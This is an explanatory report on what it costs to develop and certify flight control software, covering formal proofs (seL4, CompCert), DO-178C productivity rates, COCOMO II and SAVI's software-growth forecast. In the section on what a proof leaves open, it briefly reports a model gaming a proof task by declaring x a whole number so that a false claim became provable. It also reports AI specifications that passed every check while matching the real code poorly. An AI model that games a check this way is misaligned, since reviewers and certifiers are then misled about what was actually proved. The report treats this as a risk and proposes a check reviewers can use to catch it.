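CompCert is an optimizing C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code allows. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France began publishing it in the mid-2000s. Such a proof shows that each construct of the language translates correctly, then extends the result to whole programs by induction on their structure (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert let Airbus reduce the worst-case execution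 time of some of its software by 12%.

There is good independent evidence that the proof works. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, University of Utah, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found by feeding random programs to 11 compilers. Six years of processor time spent testing CompCert revealed no wrong translations in its verified middle stages, but did reveal errors in parts that the proof didn't cover at the time.

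### What aircraft manufacturers have done with proofs

Before DO-333 existed, Airbus began replacing unit tests, which check one function at a time, with unit proofs. It did this for part of the level A software on the A380 and later on the A400M military transport. Designers write each function's low-level requirements as a contract, and a tool called Caveat proves that the C code meets it. DO-178B had no supplement on proof, so Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative method. It also analyzed what its compiler did to the code and continued to run integration tests.

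Dassault Aviation used Frama-C on flight control software to replace some robustness tests, which check how integrated software handles abnormal inputs. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues describe both companies' work in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013).

Rockwell Collins, which makes cockpit electronics, used model checking mainly to find design errors early. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) reports that the company checked 563 properties of the software that decides what each cockpit display shows, and found 98 errors in early versions. In a project with Lockheed Martin on an unmanned aircraft, one team model-checked the logic that manages redundant sensors while another tested it. Model checking found 12 errors and testing found none.

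These measurements of errors and running time don't convert directly into money. The familiar claims about cost come mostly from surveys. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 62 industrial projects. Of these, 37% reported lower costs and 7% higher, while 35% reported shorter schedules and 12% longer. On each question, more than half the projects reported no effect or gave no answer. The respondents had chosen to use formal methods and were judging their own projects, so the figures are weak evidence that proof saves money.

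### What it cost to prove seL4 correct

The best-documented costs come from outside aviation, from the operating system kernel seL4, though engineers have since flown it on a helicopter and a quadcopter. A team at NICTA proved that seL4 does what its specification requires, finishing the first proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the 1,200 that start the system. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each line verified.

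Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how they verified the kernel. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does, then a detailed one of how it does it, then the C code. They proved that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. A program called Isabelle checked every line of both proofs. In the first proof, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. A later project extended the chain of proofs from the C code to the machine code.

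Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or changes the programmers had not made everywhere. For example, the ARM interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but the code in one place checked for zero. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

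The 2014 figures for effort, in person-years, are:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Tools, libraries and general methods for the proof | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to detailed specification | 8 |
| Proof from detailed specification to C | 3 |
| Total for the kernel and its correctness proof | 22.7 |
| Later: a hand-optimized fast path | 0.4 |
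| Later: security properties | 4.1 |
| Later: machine code | 2 |
| Later: a formal model of how the system allocates access rights | 2 |

The total is about 31 person-years. The quoted cost per line depends on which rows people count. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, an earlier paper by the project's leader, gives a total of 25 person-years, including exploratory work and models the team later abandoned.

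| Source | What the figure includes | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | The whole project, including abandoned work | 25 | $700 |
| Klein | Verifying the kernel, without building the tools | 12 | Under $350 |
| Klein | Estimate for the same team verifying a similar kernel | 8 to 10 | About $230 |
| Klein and colleagues | Design, code, proof and tools | 22.7 | $362 |
| Klein and colleagues | Estimate for designing and verifying a new kernel | 8 | $127 |

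The two papers report similar effort for the 8,700 lines, 25 and 22.7 person-years, but one gives a cost of $700 a line and the other $362. These figures imply about $244,000 and $139,000 per person-year, so most of the difference is in the price of labor. Person-years are therefore a better starting point than cost per line for comparisons with an aerospace company's costs.

Later accounts are also inconsistent about what the cost per line includes. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) says its figure of under $400 a line excludes one-off work on tools, but the 2014 paper's $362 includes that work. Potts and colleagues present the $362 as the cost of the correctness proof alone and add $78 a line for the security proofs. They estimate repeating the work would cost about $200 a line.

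The seL4 researchers compare their costs with those of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. A rule of thumb for its second-highest level is $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size. The estimate comes from Green Hills, a company that sells such a kernel, and covers design, validation, evaluation and certification.

Klein concedes that this comparison is "not entirely fair". The seL4 figures include no outside evaluation, and the Common Criteria deal mostly with security, whereas the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does. The comparison is also of little use to an aircraft manufacturer, because a DO-178C project would still have to pay for plans, trace links, target tests and audits. Comparing the proof with the kernel itself is more useful. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it took 11.5,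 about five times as much, excluding work on the tools.

### How proof effort grows with size

If proving 8,700 lines of code took about 12 person-years, proving ten times as many could take far more than 120. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues examined 15,018 theorems, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software proofs in a public archive. The length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved, counting the definitions the statement depends on. The same group had already found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

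If that held for whole programs, an 87,000-line program would take 100 times as much effort as seL4, or about 1,200 person-years. Ten programs of 8,700 lines would take 120 person-years, plus the work of proving that they fit together. This is an extrapolation, because the study measured single theorems. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* reports a similar rule, that effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the code.

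That rule cannot be exact. The same post compares seL4, which took 1.4 person-years per thousand lines, with two functions of a file system called BilbyFS, which total 500 lines and took 0.6. If effort grew with the square of size, the two functions should have taken about a seventeenth as much effort per line as seL4, but they took a little under half as much. The researchers had also written BilbyFS in a language that generates part of the proof automatically, which should have reduced the effort further.

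How hard a program is to prove correct probably depends as much on its structure as on its size. Almost every part of a kernel depends on the others, and Klein expects ordinary applications, which have clearer boundaries between parts, to be easier to prove. Flight control software has an advantage because its designers already divide it into many small functions with fixed inputs and outputs. Even so, Klein thought at the time that proving the full behavior of systems with millions of lines of code was infeasible.

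### Proofs written by AI

All these costs are based on people writing the proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the formal methods company Galois, found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many difficult steps alone but needed a person to manage the project. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proof was an ideal task for AI, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Within a year, AI systems were writing proofs far larger than the original seL4 proof.

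The largest proof effort on ordinary software so far covers 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the proofs' length as 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives it as a billion. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the first seL4 proof.

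The proved properties are much narrower than seL4's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. They show that for inputs under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This kind of proof doesn't show that the output is correct, so the limiter that always returned zero would pass too.

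Astrée proved a similar property for the A340 in 2003. Its developers tuned it to one family of programs, whereas Claude worked on the compiled code of libraries that nobody had designed for proof. This difference matters more for the off-the-shelf software around a flight control system than for the control laws.

A broader result followed in November. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. This is closer to what flight control software needs, because the proof covers what the software achieves and not only whether it crashes. However, it applies to a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled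 Signal Harness*, 2026). Reported lengths for the proof range from over three million to about 6.5 million lines.

Both projects proved properties of the machine code, and so did the security firm Zellic. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof, written by AI models with expert guidance, that covers the entire run of a Linux program on an ordinary x86 processor. With a proof about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, and a single model of the processor works for every programming language. A DO-178C applicant would also no longer need to show that the compiler preserved the properties proved about the source code. Such proofs are much longer, but their length matters less when a machine writes them.

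If proof becomes this cheap, the growth in its length may no longer limit how much software a company can verify. Somebody still has to write the specification, and AI can help there too, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues had a conventional program analyze the code, then had a model write the part of each contract that describes which memory a function may use. The results were free of errors for 92.9% of 84 real functions, compared with about a third for the best earlier tool. In avionics, a reviewer would need to catch the remaining 7.1% without knowing in advance which functions they were.

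### What a proof leaves open

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is getting the specification and the formal model of the system right. They cite research in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When asked to describe one program, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper, which passed every check but had little to do with the program.

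An AI system rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to make the statement easier to prove. In one example, a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A contract for the limiter would be provable for the same reason if its "requires" line could never be true. Reviewers can look for this by checking that at least one realistic flight condition satisfies each "requires" line.

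The proof also relies on everything beneath the program. The seL4 team assumed that the hardware, the hand-written assembly code, the startup code and the management of the processor's caches were all correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a case where such an assumption failed. Random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a data compression program, exposed a memory error in the runtime system of Lean, the language the program was written in. The proof was valid, but it did not cover the runtime system. Keles recommends naming the property proved and the parts trusted instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". DO-333 already has a similar rule on assumptions.

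Timing needs separate evidence because a contract like the limiter's doesn't cover it, and a correct elevator command is useless if it arrives after the program's slot has ended. The seL4 team calculated the kernel's longest running time with a separate tool that has its own detailed model of the processor. Airbus also uses a dedicated timing analyzer. These calculations depend on knowing how caches and shared memory behave. This is harder to know on processors with several cores, because a program on one core can slow down a program on another.

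A certification authority would have to accept all of this. An AI system that writes proofs would probably not need to be qualified as a tool, because the proof checker checks everything it produces. The checker itself would need to be qualified, in the class that DO-178C created for tools whose results justify skipping another step. This should be manageable because the checker is small. The processor model would also need to be justified and may be much larger, but several projects could share the cost.

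Reviewers at the FAA or EASA would have to read the specification, not 180 million lines of proof. At level A, someone other than the specification's author must also check it against the requirements. For the limiter, that means reading a few lines and asking whether an invalid airspeed reading should allow 25 degrees of elevator. Limited properties of neural networks can also be proved, but the specification is harder to write because developers often use a network when they can't fully state what the right output is.

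## Estimating the cost and the size that can be afforded

Teams that develop level A software finish about 3 to 12 lines of code per person per working day, counting the people who write requirements, review documents and run tests as well as the programmers. This rate comes from a 2009 study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organization, of the cost of certifying a new communications platform for aircraft. The study gives a range for each software level from A to D, which a company can use to make a rough budget.

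| Software level | Lines per person-day | Person-years for 100,000 lines | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | 38 to 152 | $76 to $303 |
| B | 8 to 20 | 23 to 57 | $45 to $114 |
| C | 15 to 40 | 11 to 30 | $23 to $61 |
| D | 25 to 64 | 7 to 18 | $14 to $36 |

The person-years assume 220 working days a year. For level A, the calculation is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{12 \times 220} \approx 38 \qquad\qquad \frac{100{,}000}{3 \times 220} \approx 152$$

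The cost per line is based on $200,000 per person-year, close to the average of the two rates that the seL4 papers imply. A 100,000-line level A program would then cost between $8 million and $30 million.

These rates are widely repeated but poorly sourced. The study labeled them "industry experience" and included other cost models that gave lower costs. It covered DO-178B, not DO-178C. Eurocontrol no longer offers the study on its website, so it is hard to find out whose experience the rates reflect.

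At the middle of each range, a line of code costs 1.6 times as much at level C as at level D, 2.0 times as much at B as at C, and 1.9 times as much at A as at B. AFuzion, a consulting firm that sells DO-178C services, calls it a myth that the biggest cost increase comes between levels B and A. The ratios support this claim, but in dollars the step from B to A is the largest. At mid-range, two lines cost about $130 at level B and one line costs about $121 at level A, so replacing a level A program with two independent level B programs saves no money.

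A finished project provides a better check. Between June 2013 and December 2017, a Brazilian company developed level A software for a fly-by-wire system, while a US supplier wrote the low-level code that communicates with the hardware. The team had 12 people at the requirements stage, 45 during coding and 55 during verification. The project produced about 170,000 lines in 270,560 hours, or five lines per person per eight-hour day. These 154 person-years would cost $31 million at the same labor rate, or about $180 a line. The company used a code generator, which should have reduced the hours. The hours may also leave out some of the supplier's work, so the true cost may be higher.

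### Figures from vendors, the trade press and the US Air Force

Published claims about the cost of certification vary far more than these rates do. According to AFuzion, DO-178B added 20% to 40% to the initial cost of developing avionics. Aviation Week's *WHILE IT MIGHT TAKE ONLY ONE MAN-YEAR* reports that level A code that takes one person-year to write could take another 6 to 10 person-years to certify, depending on how well the engineers know the standard.

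The two claims probably start from different baselines. A company that already writes requirements, reviews its code and tests it thoroughly pays a modest amount extra to do these things the way DO-178 requires. Meeting the standard costs many times more than writing the code alone. AFuzion also has a commercial reason to make the standard look affordable to new customers.

Vendors can have an interest in high figures too, and the seL4 researchers compared their costs with a vendor's figure of $1,000 a line.

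Certification can cost more than designing the product. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that this happened for the first time at Rockwell Collins, and attributes it to the difficulty of getting approved in several countries and to increasingly interconnected cockpits.

Larger data sets have not produced a precise price. SERC's *AFCAA Software Cost Estimation Metrics Manual* (2012), written for the US Air Force, uses the cost reports that defense projects file. Productivity varied so much between projects that estimates based on these reports also varied widely. A fourfold range within level A, like Eurocontrol's, may therefore be about as precise as a general figure can be. A company with records of its own past projects can estimate more precisely.

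### Why doubling the code more than doubles the cost

A constant number of lines per day implies that a program ten times as large takes ten times as much work. Experience suggests that it usually takes more. The best-known formula for this is COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues at the University of Southern California fitted to 161 completed projects:

$$\text{effort} = 2.94 \times S^{E} \times M$$

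Effort is in person-months of 152 hours, and S is the size in thousands of lines. M is the product of up to 17 multipliers for factors such as required reliability, team skill and tool quality. An average project has an M of 1.

The exponent E determines how fast effort grows with size. It ranges from 0.91 to 1.226, depending on how familiar the work is, how rigid the requirements are, how early the team settles the architecture and its risks, how well the people involved cooperate, and how mature the company's processes are. Level A flight control software has rigid requirements almost by definition, which raises E.

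The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) estimates the effort for an average project of 100,000 lines. With the exponent E at 1.15, the effort is 2.94 × 100^1.15, or 587 person-months, which is about 20 people for 30 months. The same project takes 194 person-months with the best ratings for E and 832 with the worst. When E is 1.15, doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.2.

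The manual gives two main reasons why E is usually above 1. The first is that more people have to keep each other informed. Twenty people can form 190 pairs, and forty can form 780. The second is that each new part has to work with the parts that already exist.

The Brazilian company used COCOMO II to plan its fly-by-wire project. It expected 140,000 lines, set E at 1.11 and M at 1.77, and got an estimate of 1,257 person-months over 31 months. The project took 1,780 person-months over 54 months. With the final size of 170,000 lines, the formula gives about 1,560 person-months, 12% too low, so more than half of the error in effort came from underestimating the size of the program.

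The result is good for a model that has no term for DO-178C's 71 objectives. But the planners chose M and E by judgment, and M alone raised the estimate by 75%.

### The forecast of an affordability limit

The industry program System Architecture Virtual Integration (SAVI), whose members have included Boeing, Airbus, Lockheed Martin and the FAA, used this kind of model to argue that aircraft makers would soon be unable to afford their software. *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009) reported that the software on an aircraft had doubled in size every four years since the mid-1990s. It forecast that the software would reach 27 million lines by 2014 and cost more than $10 billion. *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program* (Ward, 2012) gives the data behind the forecast.

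| Aircraft | Lines of code on board |
|---|---|
| Airbus A300B | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| Airbus A300FF | 40,000 |
| Airbus A310 | 400,000 |
| Airbus A320 | 800,000 |
| Airbus A330 and A340 | 2 million |
| Boeing 757 and 767 | 190,000 |
| Boeing 747 | 370,000 |
| Boeing 737 | 470,000 |
| Boeing 777 | 4 million |

The trend fitted to these points doubles every 3.9 years and reaches about 300 million lines of code soon after 2020. Ward stops the forecast at 27 million because anything larger would be unaffordable, and calls this the "assumed affordability limit". The limit is an assumption rather than a figure calculated from what airlines will pay or how many aircraft share the cost.

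The data are also limited. The Airbus counts come from a June 1991 conference paper, before the A330 and A340 entered service, and the Boeing counts come from a private email. Some of the growth may reflect differences in what each company counted.

SAVI's website says that the effort and cost of software "increase exponentially with SLOC" (source lines of code). If that were true, each additional million lines would multiply the effort by the same factor. If going from one million lines to two million doubled the effort, ten million lines would take 512 times as much effort as one million.

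SAVI's own example contradicts this. The F-35 fighter has about 175 times as much code as the F-16 and, by SAVI's estimate, took 300 times the effort. If effort grows as a power of size, the exponent is

$$E = \frac{\ln 300}{\ln 175} \approx 1.10$$

With that exponent, ten million lines take about 13 times as much effort as one million, not 512 times. The size of the software did grow exponentially over time. If size doubles every four years, an exponent of 1.10 means that effort grows by a factor of 2.1 in the same period.

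However, the F-35 figure is not independent evidence for the exponent. Ward's costs come from COCOMO II, and if SAVI estimated the F-35's effort the same way, the exponent of 1.10 is an assumption built into the model.

### Faults introduced early and found late

SAVI's proposed remedy is based on a second set of figures. Ward gives these by stage, showing when developers make mistakes and when they find them.

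| Stage | Faults introduced | Faults found | Relative cost of removing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, system design and software architecture | 70% | 3.5% | 1 |
| Detailed design, coding and unit test | 20% | 16% | 5 |
| Integration test | 10% | 50.5% | 16 |
| System test | 0% | 9% | 40 |
| Acceptance test | 0% | 20.5% | 110 |

By these figures, 80% of all faults are not found until integration test or later. Out of 1,000 faults, the 205 found in acceptance testing would account for nearly two-thirds of the total repair cost, because each costs 110 times as much to remove as a fault found at the start.

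Ward's table draws on a 2002 study by the US standards agency NIST, a 2004 textbook and Boehm's 1981 book. All three cover software in general, so the percentages may not hold for a DO-178C project, where reviewers check the requirements before anyone writes code. The cost ratios also compare different faults. Those that survive until acceptance testing are probably harder to find and fix than those a reviewer spots quickly, so finding them earlier might not cut the cost by a factor of 110.

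Other estimates of the ratio are much higher. In an interview for SEI Podcasts (2018), Peter Feiler, who led much of the research, said that fixing a defect at system integration test costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it at the start. At that ratio, a $10,000 fix would cost $3 million to $10 million. Because estimates run from 16 to 1,000, the general finding that later fixes cost more is more believable than any particular ratio.

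A small share of defects seems to account for most of the cost of rework. In defect records described in *The ROI of Systems Engineering*, 20% of the defects accounted for 80% of that cost, mainly because the developers had not worked out the architecture and its risks early enough. On one project, for example, they had designed a network operating system for normal conditions and neglected abnormal ones.

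SAVI integrates models of the parts before anyone builds the parts. Each supplier describes its component in a shared language called AADL, including its power draw, weight, response time, and the data it sends, with units. A tool then checks whether the descriptions are consistent with each other.

*System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Wrage and Hansson, 2010) describes a demonstration in which a tool calculated the delay from the pilot's stick, through the flight guidance system, to the control surface. The delay was 46 milliseconds, and the requirement was 25. The main cause was the fixed time slots that partitioning uses. The team could have run the program twice as often, which would have doubled its share of the processor, but chose to renegotiate the requirement. On a real aircraft, engineers might not have found the excess delay until they connected the hardware.

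*ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative* (Hansson, Helton and Feiler, 2020) estimates how much such early checks would save. For a system of 27 million lines of code, it puts the normal cost at $9.176 billion, or about $340 a line, and the saving at $2.391 billion, or 26.1%. The report reissues a study that SAVI carried out around 2010, and the saving was projected from assumed costs, not measured.

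Even if the saving is real, cost still limits how much software a company can build. With an exponent of 1.15, a 26% cut in cost lets a company build about 30% more software for the same money. At SAVI's growth rate, software would grow by that much in about a year and a half.

Results from real programs are encouraging but come from people who promote the method. Feiler reports that six weeks of modeling an upgrade to the US Army's CH-47 helicopter found 20 major integration problems and avoided a 12-month delay to a 24-month program. He worked at the Software Engineering Institute, which led the development of AADL. In a paper from the same institute, *You Can't Wait for ROI to Justify Model-Based Design and Analysis*, Schenker argues that programs should adopt such methods without waiting for a proven return. Slides by the Software Engineering Institute (2023) and its partners say that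 the cost of showing that military aircraft are airworthy is still rising, because more software brings more integration failures.

### Whether the limit is real

Aircraft since 2010 have not followed the curve. The Boeing 777 had 4 million lines in 1995, and four doublings would have given 64 million by 2011. Press reports usually put the Boeing 787, which entered service that year, at about 6.5 million. The two counts may not include the same things, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of ten.

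Cost may have slowed the growth, in which case manufacturers limited the software well before its cost reached $10 billion. Or the forecast may have been wrong about how much software an airliner needs. The line counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Lines of code are a poor measure of what a program does. SAVI defends them as easy to obtain and strongly correlated with other kinds of complexity, but the number of lines also depends heavily on the programming language. According to the COCOMO manual's conversion table, a function that takes 128 lines in C takes about 320 in assembly language and 49 in Ada 95. Rewriting an aircraft's C code in Ada 95 would therefore remove more than 60% of the lines without reducing the complexity.

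SAVI's price also looks too high for the mix of software on a real aircraft. The Brazilian project cost about $31 million for 170,000 lines. Scaled up to 27 million lines with an exponent of 1.15, it would cost 340 times as much:

$$\left(\frac{27{,}000{,}000}{170{,}000}\right)^{1.15} \times \$31\text{ million} \approx \$10.5\text{ billion}$$

That is close to SAVI's figure, but every line in the Brazilian project was level A, whereas most lines on an airliner are not. The A340's primary flight control software has 132,000 lines, less than 7% of the 2 million that Ward gives for the aircraft.

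Other systems need level A too, so the true share is higher. If it is 20%, and the rest costs as much per line as level C code at the Eurocontrol rates, the total falls to about $4.4 billion. Both figures come from scaling up one project's cost to a program 160 times as large, so they are rough at best.

By the same scaling, a company with $100 million could afford about 470,000 lines of level A code, one with $1 billion about 3.5 million, and one with $10 billion about 26 million. Ten times the money buys only about seven times the code. A primary flight control program of 130,000 to 170,000 lines is well below these limits. They become a problem if a company tries to develop all the aircraft's software to level A, or if it cannot keep the critical software separate from the rest.

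Generated code and reuse lower the cost further. COCOMO II counts the instructions an engineer gives a code generator, not the lines it produces, and leaves out off-the-shelf software. For code that a team copies and modifies, it counts a fraction that depends on how much of the design, code and testing has to change. A count of the lines on board includes all of this code in full, so two aircraft with the same total could have software costs that differ several times over.

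These savings apply more to writing and checking each part than to making the parts work together. Feiler notes that generated software on the F-35 had integration problems. Diagrams from different suppliers can still have inconsistent units or timing.

The strongest argument for a limit on size is the number of interactions between programs, not the number of lines of code. A hundred programs can form 4,950 pairs and two hundred can form 19,900, so doubling the number of programs roughly quadruples the number of pairs whose interaction could go wrong. Engineers never connect every program to every other, but even partitioned programs can affect each other through shared processors, networks and power.

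Feiler gives the example of a security engineer who switches from 128-bit to 256-bit encryption. The longer keys take more processor time, so messages arrive later. If the control law depends on those messages, the delay may create a new hazard. The change might affect only a few lines of code, so a cost model based on lines would estimate its cost at almost nothing.

He also estimates that software made up 45% of the cost of developing a system in 1997 and 66% in 2010, with 88% projected for 2024, and that rework after unit test takes about half of that total cost. If the 2010 and rework estimates are both right, about three-quarters of software spending goes to fixing the software after developers have tested its individual parts. That seems too high for flight control software, where much of the money goes into planned reviews and tests, but even half that share would be more than the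 cost of writing the code.

### What cheaper code and proof would save

Machine-written code reduces one of the smaller costs. If certification takes 6 to 10 person-years for every one spent writing code, as Aviation Week reports, eliminating the coding work would reduce the total effort by only 9% to 14%. Machine-written code could also raise other costs if a model writes more lines than a person would and each line still needs trace links, tests and a reviewer.

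Cheap proof would cut more of the cost, because DO-333 lets proof replace much of the testing and review. Hazard assessment, choosing the requirements and the authority's reviews would still cost as much as before.

Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 12% of the budget, work that a proof can replace takes 38%, and everything else takes 50%. If AI systems cut the first two costs by 90%, the total falls by 45%. With an exponent of 1.15, the same budget then covers about 68% more code, or three years of growth at the rate SAVI forecast. Cutting those two costs to zero would add little more, because the other half of the budget would remain.

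The larger saving may come from using the same tools earlier. Most faults originate in the requirements and the architecture, and model checking can catch some of them at that stage, as it did at Rockwell Collins. In SAVI's table, removing a fault then costs 1 unit, compared with 16 to 110 units later. Such checks are worth doing more often if an AI system can write the models and proofs for a small fraction of what engineers charge.

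To get that saving, a company has to spend more on the early stages of a project, where the fly-by-wire team had only 12 people. Engineers would need to write down what each part assumes about the others, and someone who understands the aircraft would need to check that those assumptions are true. A model can detect that two suppliers have specified different units, but it has more difficulty detecting that both have assumed the airspeed reading will always be valid.

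## Changing software that has already been certified

Aircraft types stay in production for decades, and manufacturers change their software many times. Each change creates a new program that needs its own evidence. Developers may reuse the old evidence for anything the change did not affect, so they must first determine what it affected.

### What a one-line fix reopens

The elevator limiter still allows 25 degrees of travel at 300 knots when the airspeed reading is invalid. The obvious fix is to edit one line so that an invalid reading also triggers the 10-degree limit:

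```c
if (!speed_valid || (speed > 250.0f) || overspeed) {
```

Before editing the line, engineers carry out a change impact analysis, following the line's trace links in both directions. Tracing upward, they find that LLR-1 and HLR-1 need rewriting and that the change conflicts with SYS-2, which gives the pilot 25 degrees at 250 knots or below. With the new code, a pilot landing without airspeed data would have only 10 degrees available to raise the nose before touchdown. Safety engineers have to decide whether that is worse than the hazard the fix removes. They might reject the fix and ask for one that also checks whether the flaps are out.

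Suppose they accept it and write an exception into SYS-2. The links from SYS-2 lead down to test 2, which expects 20 degrees and should now expect 10. MC/DC also requires a new test, with an invalid reading of 200 knots and no overspeed warning, because no existing test shows that the validity flag alone can change the outcome. Testers then run all eleven tests again, with and without coverage recording.

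| Item | Total after the change | New, edited or checked again |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 8 | 3 |
| Tests | 11 | 2 |
| Test results | 22 | 22 |
| Trace links | 47 | 37 |
| Review and analysis records | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 96 | 72 |

The original function needed ten items per line of code, and this edit needs 72 for one line. Tools can regenerate the test results and many of the links. The expensive parts are the reviews and the decision about SYS-2.

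### How much to test again

Rebuilding the program after an edit can also affect unchanged code, because the compiler may move other functions to new addresses in memory, which can change how long they take to run. In its guidance on software changes, the FAA has therefore asked applicants to examine memory and timing margins, data and control flow, inputs and outputs, development tools and any partitioning, as well as the trace links. If a function's machine code is identical to the old version, developers can argue that its own tests still count, but they must repeat tests of the whole program on the target computer.

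COCOMO II, the cost model that the Brazilian fly-by-wire team used, has a formula for modified software. Leaving out the effort of understanding the old code, it converts a program of S lines into an equivalent amount of new code:

$$S_{\text{equivalent}} = S \times (0.4\,D + 0.3\,C + 0.3\,I)$$

D and C are the fractions of the design and code that change. I is the integration and testing effort, as a fraction of what a new program of the same size would need.

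If a team changes 1% of the design and code of a 170,000-line program and has to redo 20% of the integration and testing, the effort is equivalent to developing 6.7% of the program, or about 11,400 lines, although the team edited only 1,700. At the Brazilian team's rate of five lines per person per day, that is about ten person-years, compared with one and a half for the edited lines alone.

Most of that cost is the same however small the edit, so companies save up changes and release them together. Ten separate releases, each changing 1%, would cost the equivalent of 67% of the program. One release changing 10%, with the same 20% of testing, would cost 13%. But a known fault may then stay in service for years until the next release.

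Partitioning reduces the amount of retesting. In the computer with 30,000 lines that move the elevators and 120,000 that record maintenance data, repeating 20% of the testing costs the equivalent of 9,000 lines for the whole computer but only 1,800 for the elevator program. Engineers can change the maintenance program without revisiting any level A evidence, provided that it still fits its memory and time slot and sends the same data to the other programs. If it needs a longer slot, they must check the timing of every program that loses time as a result.

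Reusable certified parts save money in a similar way. Since 2004 the FAA has let suppliers get their evidence for a component, such as an operating system, accepted for use in later projects. The buyer repeats only the work that depends on its own hardware and settings. But when the supplier corrects a fault in the component, every buyer who wants the correction has to do an impact analysis.

Proofs also need repair after a change. The seL4 researchers reported that one new feature changed less than 5% of the kernel's code but took about a person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original proof effort, because many other parts of the proof depended on it. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this work, but someone would still have to decide what to do about SYS-2.

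### Approval and installation

How much the authority is involved depends on whether the change is major or minor, terms that have different meanings for failure conditions. Under US rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. EASA's guidance treats a change to level A or B machine code as major unless it only varies a parameter within a range the developer has already verified. The limiter fix would be major. Raising its threshold from 250 knots to 255 might be minor if the original tests had covered thresholds up to 260.

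Once the authority approves the new version, the manufacturer sends airlines a service bulletin with instructions for installing it. Airlines can usually choose whether and when to install it. If the old version is unsafe, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, which requires the change by a deadline. Mechanics load the new program through a data connection or, on older equipment, replace the computer. For a while, an airline may fly some aircraft with the old version and some with the new, so manufacturers also have to check that each version works with the other equipment on board.

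### Why certified software stays on old processors

The certification evidence for a flight control program covers one version of the code running on one type of processor. Suppose the program takes at most 4 milliseconds of a 5-millisecond slot. On a newer chip, it may run twice as fast on average and still overrun the slot in rare cases, for example when another core is using the shared memory. The newer chip may also fail differently. For example, high-energy particles can flip stored bits, and how often this happens depends on how the chip is made. Engineers designed the program's checks for the faults they expected from the old chip.

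Chip makers stop producing most processors long before an airliner goes out of production. An aircraft manufacturer or its supplier can then move the software to a new processor and pay to verify it again, or buy enough of the old processors to last.

A rough calculation shows why buying a stockpile is attractive. A manufacturer that builds 500 aircraft a year for 20 years, with ten flight control processors in each, needs 100,000 processors plus spares. At $100 each, the 100,000 would cost $10 million. Moving a program like the Brazilian one to a new processor without changing its design or code, but with full integration and testing, would cost 30% of $31 million by the COCOMO formula, or about $9 million. The company would also have to design new circuit boards, produce the hardware evidence that DO-254 requires and get the result approved on each aircraft type. A stockpile avoids that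 work, but it ties up money for decades and limits later versions of the software to the speed and memory of the old chip.

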